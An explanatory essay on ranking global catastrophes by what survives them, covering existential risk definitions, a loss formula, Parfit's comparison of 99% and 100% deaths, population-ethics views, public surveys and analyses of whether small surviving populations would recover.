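# Comparing catastrophes by what survives them rather than by how many people die

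## What a death toll leaves out

Researchers on global catastrophic risk study events that could cause serious harm worldwide, such as nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence. Much of their work compares these events, because governments and funders cannot guard equally against all of them and need some idea of which would be worse. The most familiar measure is the number of people an event kills. Another is what remains afterwards: how many people survive, what they can rebuild, which records they inherit, and whether other intelligent beings might one day take humanity's place.

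Two hypothetical catastrophes show how ranking by deaths can differ from ranking by what survives. In the first, a disease kills nine people in ten and then dies out, leaving factories, seed stocks and libraries intact. In the second, a nuclear war and the famine after it also kill nine people in ten, but fires destroy factories, seed stocks and libraries, and smoke in the upper atmosphere dims the sun for years. With a world population of a little over 8 billion, each event kills roughly 7.4 billion people and leaves some 800 million alive. Ranking catastrophes by deaths alone makes the two equally bad, even though survivors of the disease inherit more working equipment than they can use, while survivors of the war have to farm in the cold with whatever did not burn.

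Both events are more severe than anything on record at world scale. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after European colonists arrived. By comparison, the influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people. For nuclear war, the review cites one modelling team's figure of more than 5 billion deaths after an exchange between Russia and the United States, and a second team's prediction of much less soot and a milder outcome.

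Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that similar losses can be followed by very different futures, depending on whether the survivors keep or permanently lose their knowledge, their ability to coordinate and their means of rebuilding. They conclude that mortality alone cannot measure how severe a catastrophe is for humanity's long-term prospects.

### Global catastrophe, collapse, extinction and existential catastrophe

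Writers on the subject use four terms that are easy to run together.

A **global catastrophe** is an event that does serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers. The term has no single precise definition, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, and proposed thresholds differ widely. Bostrom and Ćirković, who edited an early collection on the subject, suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at the death of 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza meets the first threshold, since even the lowest estimate of its toll is 17.4 million, but not the second. The U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk without a death threshold, as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale.

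**Collapse** means a large and lasting loss of the institutions, technology and economy that sustain present civilisation, with some people still alive. Discussions of collapse usually start with the work of Joseph Tainter. According to Roman's *Theories and Models*, Tainter treats collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. This description does not imply that the loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, and that failing to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

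**Human extinction** is the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the whole range of environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce.

An **existential catastrophe** permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts a risk as existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early, or to permanently destroy most of that life's potential to develop in a desirable way (*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, 2012). Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, sorts such catastrophes by the kind of future humanity is locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible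 form.

An event can fit one of these terms without fitting another. The 1918 influenza was a global catastrophe by the lower threshold, but no worldwide collapse followed. The burning of the cities in the second invented event would be a collapse, but not an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuilt everything within two thousand years. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes an existential catastrophe without extinction, in which a war or pandemic leaves a much smaller humanity living at subsistence level and advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges. It also describes extinction without existential catastrophe, in which *Homo sapiens* evolves so far that its descendants count as a different species, which could happen without anyone dying early.

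Death tolls are least useful for assessing an existential catastrophe that kills no one, which a ranking by deaths would place below a fatal road accident. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost any real influence over civilisation's direction, for instance because they handed one decision after another to automated systems and can no longer take them back.

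Bostrom and Ord count a collapse from which nobody ever recovers as an existential catastrophe, but it is not an existential risk in American law, because the U.S. Code limits that term to outcomes that would result in human extinction. The word "humanity" can also mislead. Bostrom uses it to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord includes any new moral agents that humans give rise to, in a passage that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes at length. Whether AI systems count as part of humanity in this sense is disputed. Here, "human extinction" always refers to the biological species.

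### Why the future enters the count

Most of the interest in what survives a catastrophe comes from concern for people who do not yet exist. Longtermism, as ÓhÉigeartaigh summarizes it, is an ethical framework that places a high moral value on the lives of unborn generations and on humanity's future achievements. It often goes together with the **total view**, which holds that an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, counting everyone who ever lives. The two are separate, since a person could care a great deal about the far future because of the art or knowledge it might hold, without thinking that adding up welfare is the right way to judge outcomes.

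Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there is room for 10<sup>16</sup> more lives, or ten million billion. Including space settlement or minds that run on computers would raise that figure enormously. He also notes that the two world wars, the 1918 influenza and the Holocaust scarcely register on a graph of world population over the last century. An existential catastrophe would show up as a sharp drop, but he thinks the main harm would be the loss of everything that would have come later. He takes this point from Derek Parfit, who compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills them all.

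Many people reject some part of this. Greaves notes that it is unclear how bad extinction is on "person-affecting" approaches, which judge how bad an outcome is by its effects on particular people. Greaves adds that views giving strong priority to relieving suffering may not count extinction as bad at all. Some writers think humans do so much harm to other animals that early human extinction would be an improvement. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a more practical complaint, that focusing on hypothetical future lives draws attention away from catastrophes that existing peoples, especially marginalised and indigenous ones, are already living through. A useful way of comparing catastrophes has to accommodate these views as well as Bostrom's.

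### A formula for the loss

The different kinds of loss can go into one line:

**loss = D + H + V × [1 − r·q − (1 − r)·s]**

This is a bookkeeping device for finding the point of disagreement between two people who rank catastrophes differently. It is not a theory that any philosopher has defended. Here are its terms, with made-up values for the two invented events.

| Term | Meaning | Disease, everything intact | War, cities burned |
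|---|---|---|---|
| D | harm to people alive when the event strikes | about 7.4 billion deaths | about 7.4 billion deaths |
| H | worth of the objects and records destroyed | close to zero | large |
| V | value of the future that people could have expected | the same | the same |
| r | chance that human civilisation recovers | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| q | value of the recovered future, as a fraction of V | 0.90 | 0.70 |
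| s | expected value of what successors do if civilisation does not recover, as a fraction of V | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| bracket | fraction of V lost | 0.14 | 0.54 |

The expression in brackets takes the whole expected future as 1 and subtracts what remains after the catastrophe. Civilisation recovers with probability r, and its future is then worth q. With probability 1 − r it does not recover, and the beings that take humanity's place (a later species, aliens or AI systems) produce a future worth s on average. For the disease, the recovery term is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and the replacement term is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which leaves a loss of 0.14.

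H covers only the value that a library or a cathedral has in its own right. Its usefulness to survivors belongs in r and q, so including it in H as well would count it twice.

V is close to a quantity that Greaves defines, the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Specifying a painless extinction keeps the suffering of the dying in D and out of V. But her quantity is the difference between two futures, so the achievements of any species that would replace humans already reduce it. Because s accounts for successors separately, V has to be the value of the expected future compared with one in which nobody replaces humanity. Likewise, s should include only what successors do because humans are gone, which excludes the achievements of a distant alien civilisation that would have flourished anyway.

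Both r and q are needed because recovery can be real but incomplete. Arepo (2025) argues in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* that each civilisation uses up the most accessible resources, which might sharply lower a later civilisation's chance of flourishing. Survivors could then regain today's technology, making r high, but still face worse prospects than people do now, making q less than 1. Neither q nor s has to lie between 0 and 1. If successors filled the world with suffering, s would be negative and the loss could exceed V.

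*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were troubled by the case of a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. Under Bostrom's definition, it is hard to say whether the regime's arrival is an existential catastrophe, because the loss may not be permanent. They answer that potential "isn't binary". On their definition, most of the expected value is lost when the regime arrives, and most of the remainder is lost if the hope of escape later disappears.

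The fraction that must be lost for a catastrophe to count as "existential" is a matter of choice. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. With the made-up values in the table, the burned world crosses the 50% threshold but not the 90% one, and the intact world crosses neither.

Setting some of the terms to extreme values is a way to check the formula:

- If V and H are both zero, only D remains. Provided D counts deaths and nothing else, this is the death-toll ranking.
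- If r and q are both 1, civilisation certainly recovers and loses none of its prospects. The bracket comes to zero, s drops out, and the loss is D + H: the people who died and the things that burned.
- If r and s are both 0, there is no recovery and no worthwhile successor. The bracket comes to 1 and the loss is D + H + V, which is everything.

The first of these cases shows that ranking catastrophes by death toll is not neutral. Anyone who does so in effect assumes either that the future has no value of its own or that all catastrophes with the same toll damage the future, and the world's records and objects, to the same extent. Either assumption could be defended, but they need different defences because the first is about ethics and the second is about how the world works. The two invented events were designed to violate the second assumption.

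The formula also treats recovery as something that either happens or does not, so a long cycle of rebuilding and collapse has to be averaged into q. It leaves out people who live on for ages without ever recovering. A population of a million that lasted a million years would amount to about 10 billion lives, which is a millionth of Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> but more than either invented event kills. Leaving them out is therefore harmless only for someone who already thinks that V is very large.

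In the table, the war destroys 0.40 of V more than the disease does. If each future life counts as much as each death, that extra loss equals the entire death toll of 7.4 billion once V reaches about 18.5 billion lives. At the present rate of some 130 million births a year, that many people would be born in less than a century and a half, so the difference matters even without assuming billion-year futures or space settlement. On Bostrom's figure, the extra loss is more than 500,000 times the death toll. For someone who holds that people who never come to exist lose nothing, V is zero, and the two events differ only in the burned libraries and the harder lives of the survivors.

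## Whether the death of everyone is a different kind of loss

People who disagree about V, the value of the future that a catastrophe can remove, also disagree about how much worse it is to kill everyone than to kill nearly everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the standard version of this comparison near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Philosophy Now's *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* reprints. He asked his readers to consider three outcomes:

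1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit took it for granted that a war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, and that a war that kills everyone is worse still. He asked which of these two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and 99%, but he believed the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

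### What Parfit's argument needs

In a world of 8.2 billion people, a war that kills 99% of them causes about 8.1 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds another 82 million. If only deaths count, the step from peace to the 99% war is therefore 99 times as large as the step from that war to extinction. Parfit thought the second step was the greater loss because it would end a human history that the 99% war would only interrupt. The rest of that history could be vastly longer than the few thousand years of civilisation so far.

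This argument works only if three disputable premises hold: the lives of people who do not yet exist matter when comparing outcomes, those lives would be good on the whole, and the surviving 1% would rebuild.

Parfit had no complete theory to support the first premise. He spent part of the same book looking for what he called Theory X, a general account of how to weigh the number of people who live against the quality of their lives, but admitted that he had failed to find it. One obstacle was a result he named the Repugnant Conclusion. If extra lives always add value, for any population of very happy people there is some much larger population, with lives barely worth living, that would be better. Someone can accept Parfit's verdict on the two wars without accepting this conclusion, but they still need some account of how to add up the value of future lives.

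Parfit became more cautious about the second premise. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes how Parfit returned in 2011 to the question of whether all of future history would be worth having. Parfit leaned towards yes, but wrote that our descendants "might" make the future very good, which Mogensen points out is much weaker than saying that they will.

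The third premise is factual, and critics have attacked it on demographic grounds. If the 82 million survivors of the 99% war eventually died out, humanity would lose the same future as in the 100% war, only more slowly.

The loss formula shows how much recovery Parfit's answer requires. Suppose that no successors replace humanity (s = 0) and that V is so large that the deaths themselves add little to the loss. The first step, from peace to a war that kills 99% of people, then destroys V × (1 − r·q). The second step, from that war to killing everyone, destroys the remaining V × r·q, so it is larger only if r·q is more than one half. With the made-up values given earlier for a disease that leaves everything intact, r·q is 0.855 and the second step is about six times the first. With the values for a war that burns the cities, r·q is 0.42 and the first step is larger. Two people could therefore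 agree about the value of future lives and still answer Parfit's question differently, because one expects survivors to recover and the other does not.

If recovery is likely, the second step exceeds the first even at a fairly modest V. This happens once V reaches about 11 billion lives, if r·q is 0.855 and each unborn life counts as equal to one death.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Philosophers who study the ethics of extinction distinguish the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as one might distinguish dying from being dead. A person can dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or can dread both. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be terrible if it involved mass suffering and early death. Philosophers disagree about whether the state that follows is also bad, and their answers fall into three groups.

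On **equivalence views**, going extinct is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. A war that kills everyone is the worst possible war, but only because it has the highest death toll. If everyone freely decided not to have children and humanity faded out peacefully, nothing bad would have happened.

On **further-loss views**, extinction is also bad because of what is lost once nobody is left. Many who hold such a view think the loss consists of all the good lives that would have followed. Others emphasise art, knowledge and unfinished projects, or the value of humanity itself.

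**Pro-extinctionism** is the view that it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to continue. Most people who hold this view still regard violent extinction as a horror and would accept only a peaceful and voluntary end.

On a graph of how bad a catastrophe is against the share of people it kills, the line for all three families of views rises as more people die. At 100%, it levels off on an equivalence view, jumps on a further-loss view and drops on a pro-extinctionist view.

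### The case for counting only the dying

Equivalence views are based on the thought that once everyone is dead, there is nobody left for whom things are going badly. Jan Narveson developed an influential version of this thought in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). Critics had taken the utilitarian goal of the greatest happiness of the greatest number to mean that utilitarians should want as many happy people as possible. Narveson replied that the principle means "for all persons x, x should be as happy as possible". This is the same as saying that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, which does not call for more people.

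Narveson thought parents could have a duty not to create someone. According to the abstract of *Utilitarianism and new generations*, a possible child's misery would be a reason not to have the child, but its happiness would not be a reason to have it. Philosophers now call this the procreation asymmetry. Decades later, Narveson summed up the paper's main point as a commitment to making people happy rather than to creating happy people.

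Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar position from a different moral theory, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. In this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and a person may reject a principle only because of what it does to individuals, not because of the impersonal value of an outcome. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) quote her central argument in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. If people follow a principle that permits extinction, those who would otherwise have been born never exist, so they bear no burden and have no standpoint from which to object. For Finneron-Burns, extinction can still be wrong because of pain, early death and psychological harm, but only when these happen to people who exist.

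Knowing that extinction is coming may itself add suffering, which slightly complicates the comparison between 99% and 100%. People facing certain extinction cannot hope, as people facing a 99% catastrophe can, that someone will remember them and carry on their work. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, mentions a related suggestion by Samuel Scheffler, that extinction is bad partly because it undermines people's ability to value things in the present. An equivalence theorist can accept all this, because it belongs in D, the harm to people alive at the time. The extra distress could make the second step the larger one, but only if it were about 98% as bad as an early death for each person alive. A catastrophe that came without warning would cause no such distress.

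#### Can an outcome be worse if it is worse for no one?

Parfit (2017) replied to arguments like Narveson's in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, an unfinished essay published after his death. He imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and history ends when they die. If an outcome can be worse only when it is worse for somebody, there is nothing to regret in this outcome.

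Parfit rejects this principle because of what it implies in other cases. In one of his examples, Clare can conceive a child now who will live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait. But the first child's life would be well worth living, and that child would not exist if she waited, so conceiving now is not worse for that child. An outcome can therefore be worse without being worse for anyone. The same problem arises on a larger scale with energy policy, because a choice between cheap and clean energy changes who meets whom and when they have children. After a few centuries, the people harmed by a warmer climate would owe their existence to the cheap-energy policy.

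Clare's case is strong evidence against the general principle, but it does not show that adding happy people makes the world better, because one child is born in both of her options. Parfit treated the two questions separately and acknowledged that some people find it plausible that extra good lives are not better in themselves. An equivalence theorist could therefore accept that it matters which people exist, if people are going to exist, and still deny that it matters whether anyone does.

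Beard and Kaczmarek argue that coming into existence can be good for a person without being *better* for that person than never existing. On this account, people who prevent a good life from starting fail to provide a benefit, even though they impose no burden. Finneron-Burns treats avoiding burdens as all there is to a person's interests, but Beard and Kaczmarek think it is at most half. They also point out that bringing someone into a life of misery would clearly wrong that person, which makes it odd to insist that existence can be bad for someone but not good.

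One worry about this reply is that if every possible person could object to never being born, hardly any principle would be acceptable, because almost everything people do affects who will be born. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that benefits to existing people could take priority over the benefit of being brought into existence.

However, giving unborn people less weight may not change the ranking of the two wars. Even if each of Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives counted for only a thousandth of a death, together they would outweigh the deaths of everyone now alive more than a thousand times over. With numbers this large, an equivalence theorist can keep the first step larger only by giving future lives little or no weight, or by denying that their value keeps adding up. Beard and Kaczmarek accept that nothing in their paper would force a contractualist who gives future lives no weight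 to reconsider.

Another argument is aimed at people who are unsure whether future lives count. If they think there is even a modest chance that those lives do, the number of lives at stake may be enough to settle what they should do. But Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, warns that this reasoning seems to lead to the "fanatical" conclusion that it is acceptable to make everyone's life much worse for a tiny chance of humanity surviving forever.

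### The case for a further loss

Mogensen begins by observing that even if humanity does not go extinct, billions of people will still die, many of them horribly and before their time. The deaths therefore cannot be all that makes extinction stand out. The main difference seems to be that people who die in an ordinary century are survived by others.

Jeff McMahan, who regards extinction as the worst outcome that could realistically happen, tries to explain why it matters so much that others live on after us. Roberts reconstructs his argument from a case invented by Jonathan Glover, in which a pill gives everyone alive the best life they could have but makes them all infertile. In Roberts's illustrative numbers, each living person has a welfare of 8 without the pill, and a great many future people will have a welfare of 10. With the pill, each living person has 10 and nobody comes after them.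 Taking the pill is better for everyone who will ever exist, so if it still makes things worse, the reason must have to do with the people who never get to live. McMahan concludes that such people matter for their own sakes, and that never existing deprives them of a benefit.

Roberts finds it hard to imagine people who are not bothered by being the last generation, or who get well-being from a pill. But Glover's case removes the suffering and early death that dominate most thinking about extinction, and so isolates V as Greaves's painless extinction does.

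Roberts agrees with McMahan that merely possible people matter, and even that they lose something by not existing, but she denies that this loss always counts. On her "loss distinction thesis", a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some point in that outcome. A child who lives in misery exists, so the child's suffering makes the world worse. A child who would have been happy but is never born does not exist in the world where the loss occurs, so that loss does not count. The thesis gives a principled basis for the asymmetry that Narveson defended. Roberts also thinks it fits the way people judge parents, who have no obligation to have children but are obliged to treat the children they have well.

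McMahan has long doubted the asymmetry. In the abstract of *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, he argues that it depends on an ad hoc claim about the different ways good and bad states have value. He finds it easier to accept that harms in general count for more than benefits do. But this would justify only a milder version of the asymmetry, in which people still have some reason to create lives worth living.

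He also imagines that people could populate a distant planet with a huge number of human beings, most of whom would have good lives, though a small minority would certainly be miserable. If misery counts and happiness does not, populating the planet must be wrong, which is hard to believe. Beard and Kaczmarek make a similar point against Johann Frick, a contractualist who holds that extra good lives are neutral. On his view, a new population much like the present one would make the world worse, because only its few bad lives would count.

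Roberts replies by considering the choice from each possible settler's position. Nobody knows in advance who will be miserable, and each settler has a very good chance of a good life. The gamble is therefore reasonable for each of them, just as a parent may choose a risky treatment that will probably help a child greatly. So populating the planet is permissible, even though the majority's happiness never cancels the minority's misery.

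That answer works better for judging choices than for ranking outcomes. Roberts accepts that the populated world, with its miserable minority, is worse than a world where the planet stays empty. But any long human future will also contain some miserable lives. If one in a thousand of Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> people were miserable, that would be ten trillion people, far more than the 82 million who separate the 99% war from the 100% war. So the 99% war, if followed by recovery, seems to be the worse outcome. Roberts claims only that working to prevent extinction may be permissible. Not everyone accepts this kind of inference, and Mogensen argues that the asymmetry does not support antinatalism, the view that it is bad to bring people into existence. Still, anyone who adopts the asymmetry to stay neutral about extinction needs an argument that it does not lead to favouring extinction.

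McMahan also faces a problem, which he admits in a passage Roberts quotes. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to prevent extinction is also weaker than many people think. If the reason is strong, it explains why extinction would be so bad, but it also implies that people have a duty to have children much more often than most would accept. One way to avoid this dilemma is to say that preventing extinction matters for reasons unrelated to the number of happy lives. Frick does this when he says humanity has "final value", meaning that it is worth preserving for its own sake. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues against counting such values in addition to the welfare of future people.

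Someone who locates the further loss in future welfare should not treat a death toll of 100% as special. Da Silva argues that if extinction is bad because it prevents good lives, large enough gains to people already alive could make up for it, at least in principle. He also thinks this account explains why the death of the last person would not be the worst death in history, because the possibility of future generations has already been lost by then. The jump in the graph therefore comes earlier, when too few people remain to continue the species, and it may be more of a steep slope. A war that kills 99.99% and leaves 820,000 people scattered across several continents could be nearly as bad as Parfit's third outcome, and much worse than his second.

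### The case that extinction would be an improvement

The best-known pro-extinctionist is David Benatar, whom Mogensen quotes as saying it would be better "if there were no more people (and indeed no more conscious life)". He argues from another asymmetry, that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who misses out. An empty world therefore has something good about it and nothing bad, while every actual life contains some pain. He thinks the only acceptable route to extinction is for people to stop having children, and he does not recommend killing anyone.

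In the loss formula, a pro-extinctionist gives V a negative value, which produces an unusual ranking of Parfit's three outcomes. If the survivors recover fully, the 99% war is worse than both peace and the 100% war, because it combines nearly all of the killing with all of the later lives that Benatar thinks should not begin.

Roberts objects to antinatalism with an example from her own life. She had two children and could have had a third. Suppose the third child would have had the best life possible, and nobody else, human or animal, would have been any worse off. An antinatalist has to say that having this child would have made the world worse, which Roberts finds highly implausible. Parfit objects to the related view that having children is wrong because most lives contain so much suffering. He thinks this view was fairly plausible in earlier centuries, but that future people would be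 able to prevent most suffering.

Neither objection answers a second kind of pro-extinctionism, which is based on what humans do to other animals. Mogensen cites Todd May, who takes seriously the idea that human extinction might be desirable because people torment so many animals and will probably continue to. Roberts's example excludes such effects by stipulation, and Parfit's hope concerns human suffering. Unlike Benatar's argument, the animal-based one depends on facts about farming and habitat loss, and it would lose its force if people stopped treating animals so badly.

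### How ordinary people compare 80% with 100%

Parfit's prediction about most people went untested for 35 years, until Schubert, Caviola and Faber put a version of his question to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They report a total of 2,507 participants, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students.

They first asked 183 Americans about extinction on its own. About 78% called it bad, and on average they felt strongly that it needs to be prevented (6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). The better they expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was.

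In the main experiments, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that immediately kills everyone. Those who put no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last then said whether the step from the first outcome to the second or from the second to the third was greater. Schubert and colleagues counted anyone who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. The change also makes the second step easier to choose, because it now contains a quarter as many deaths as the first instead of about a hundredth.

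The experiment included 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans and 196 students at Oxford. Each participant saw one of up to five versions. One replaced humans with zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third asked participants to keep the long-term consequences in mind, and explained that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe but not from extinction. A fourth described a future without war, crime or sadness for as long as humanity survived.

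| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (80% or 100% die) | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share of participants with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.*

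As Parfit expected, a clear majority of every group thought the first step was greater in the standard version. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this is partly because participants feel strongly for the victims, which focuses them on the immediate harm. More participants look past that harm when the victims are zebras, or when people are sterilized and nobody dies. The second suggested reason is that participants tend not to think about the long term unless someone mentions it. The evidence for the first reason is mixed, since the sterility version had no statistically significant effect in the American sample.

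The very good future version had the largest effect, but it changed several things at once. It told participants that humanity would definitely return to its original size after the 80% catastrophe, whereas the long-term reminder said only that recovery was possible. It also told them that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. In the loss formula, it raised V and set both r and q close to 1. The quality of the future alone therefore cannot explain the difference between 50% and 77% in the British sample. Even with recovery guaranteed and a near-perfect future, about a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans still thought the first step was greater.

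The percentages also leave out everyone who gave an unexpected ranking. In the standard version, 17% of the British participants and 34% of the Oxford students did so. Some may have misread the question, but others may have thought a world with no people would be better than one with a few miserable survivors. A convinced pro-extinctionist would therefore have been excluded.

Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, whom they recruited partly through an effective altruism newsletter. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the standard version and 95% did in the version with a very good future. The 86% figure is based on only 28 answers, but the difference from the public is very large.

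### Later surveys

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) carried out five more studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, published as *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* and first circulated as *Beliefs about the end of humanity*. Between 66% and 70% of participants thought extinction within the next century would be bad, between 6% and 9% thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. The share who thought it would be bad is broadly in line with the 78% in the earlier American survey, which offered no middle option.

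Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, though they did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Only the last fits an equivalence view. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they thought both would be bad.

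When American participants ranked eight social issues, however, they put preventing extinction sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a separate survey, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become society's top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%.

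A 5% chance of extinction amounts to about 410 million expected deaths among people now alive, which would be a strong reason to rank extinction above homelessness even for someone who gave future generations no weight. Something other than indifference to the future must therefore explain these answers, so they should not be read as a rejection of the further-loss view. Coleman and colleagues tried to change the rankings in two experiments. In one, participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people, which halved the chance of extinction they required for it to be the top priority. In the other, they received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences. Neither experiment changed how highly participants prioritised extinction against other issues.

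Another study suggests that people value the length of human history separately from the number of lives in it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, found that people preferred a long future with few people alive at a time, such as a million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter one. Someone who only added up welfare would have no reason to care how it was spread over time.

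### Survey answers as evidence about the right ranking

Survey results from Britain and the United States support Parfit's claim about what most people believe, but surveys cannot test his claim that most people are mistaken, because a majority can overlook something important. Schubert and colleagues also warn that their participants' answers may not reflect well-considered views. In both national samples, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which could mean that careful thought leads people towards Parfit's view.

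The effect of the long-term reminder is harder to interpret, because it may have made participants consider something they had overlooked, or it may have signalled which answer the researchers expected. The experiments did not include a matching reminder about the suffering of the 80%, which might have pushed answers the other way.

The 23% in the British standard version also does not measure how many people hold a further-loss view, because that version did not mention recovery. A participant who cared deeply about future generations, but assumed that civilisation would never recover from losing four people in five, would have good reason to choose the first step. A better survey would ask people how likely they think recovery is before asking Parfit's question, to separate their beliefs about r from their beliefs about V.

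The results matter for arguments that begin from intuition. McMahan starts from the conviction that extinction is the worst thing that could realistically happen, and looks for a theory to explain it. Most people share part of that conviction, since they think extinction would be bad even if it were painless. But without prompting, most do not also believe that losing the last fifth of humanity would be worse than losing the first four fifths, so a philosopher who relies on that claim has to argue for it.

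## Whether a small surviving population would last

Parfit assumed that the people left after a war that killed 99% of humanity would rebuild. They would have to survive first, so r, the chance that civilisation recovers, is the chance that some people last through the decades and centuries after a collapse, multiplied by the chance that their descendants then regain an industrial civilisation. The few people who have studied the chance of survival in detail tend to think it is high, at least until losses go well beyond 99%.

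The researcher Carl Shulman points out that if 99% of people died, about 80 million would be left, which is more than the Roman Empire held. They would know about crop rotation and the mouldboard plough, and they would inherit vast stocks of goods. But most Romans lived off established farmland in a normal climate. Many of the survivors would have no experience growing food, and after some catastrophes they would have to learn in a colder climate.

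### Rodriguez's three catastrophes

In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez published an analysis of whether a collapse of civilisation would lead "more or less directly" to extinction, meaning within about a generation and without a second, unrelated disaster. She counts it as a collapse when nearly all the world's critical systems (industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government) are down at the same time for more than six months. Her three cases differ in the damage done as well as the number killed.

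| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial deaths | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Initial survivors | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Infrastructure | intact | major damage | extensive damage |
| Climate | unchanged | severe cooling for up to a decade | severe cooling for up to a decade |
| Example | limited pandemic | nuclear war | war with nuclear and biological weapons |
| Alive after the famine, fighting and disasters that follow | 10–100 million, if civilisation collapses at all | hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | tens of thousands |
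| Direct extinction | "exceedingly unlikely" | "very unlikely" | "fairly unlikely" |

One commenter takes Rodriguez's "very unlikely" to mean a chance of 1% to 10%, and another puts her estimates as a whole between 0.01 and 0.3. Rodriguez writes that the extra obstacles in Case 3 raise her estimate by only 10–20% over Case 2. If she means percentage points, the first commenter's reading gives a chance of extinction in Case 3 between 11% and 30%. One sentence in her discussion calls extinction in Case 3 "fairly likely", but a commenter flagged this as a slip, since she writes the opposite in both her summary and her conclusion. On these figures, Case 3 kills only 11% more people than Case 2 but is at least twice as likely to end in extinction.

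Each case changes several things at once, so the effect of losing people cannot be separated from the effect of losing infrastructure or warmth. None of the cases matches the hypothetical disease that kills nine people in ten and leaves everything else intact. Her reasoning implies that survivors of that disease would be safer than those in Case 2, because there would be just as many of them, with more food and a normal climate.

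### What the survivors would eat

Rodriguez gives a lot of weight to a "grace period" in which survivors live on supplies left from before the catastrophe while they learn to feed themselves. She takes the term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. In Case 1, she estimates that these supplies would support billions of people for several months to a year. For Case 2, she assumes that the war destroys 55% of supplies, because about 55% of people live in countries that have nuclear weapons or belong to a nuclear alliance. The rest would last the survivors between about a year and a decade or more. In Case 3, even the scarcest goods would last 50 years and grain would last for centuries if nothing spoiled, but spoilage would cut this to years or decades.

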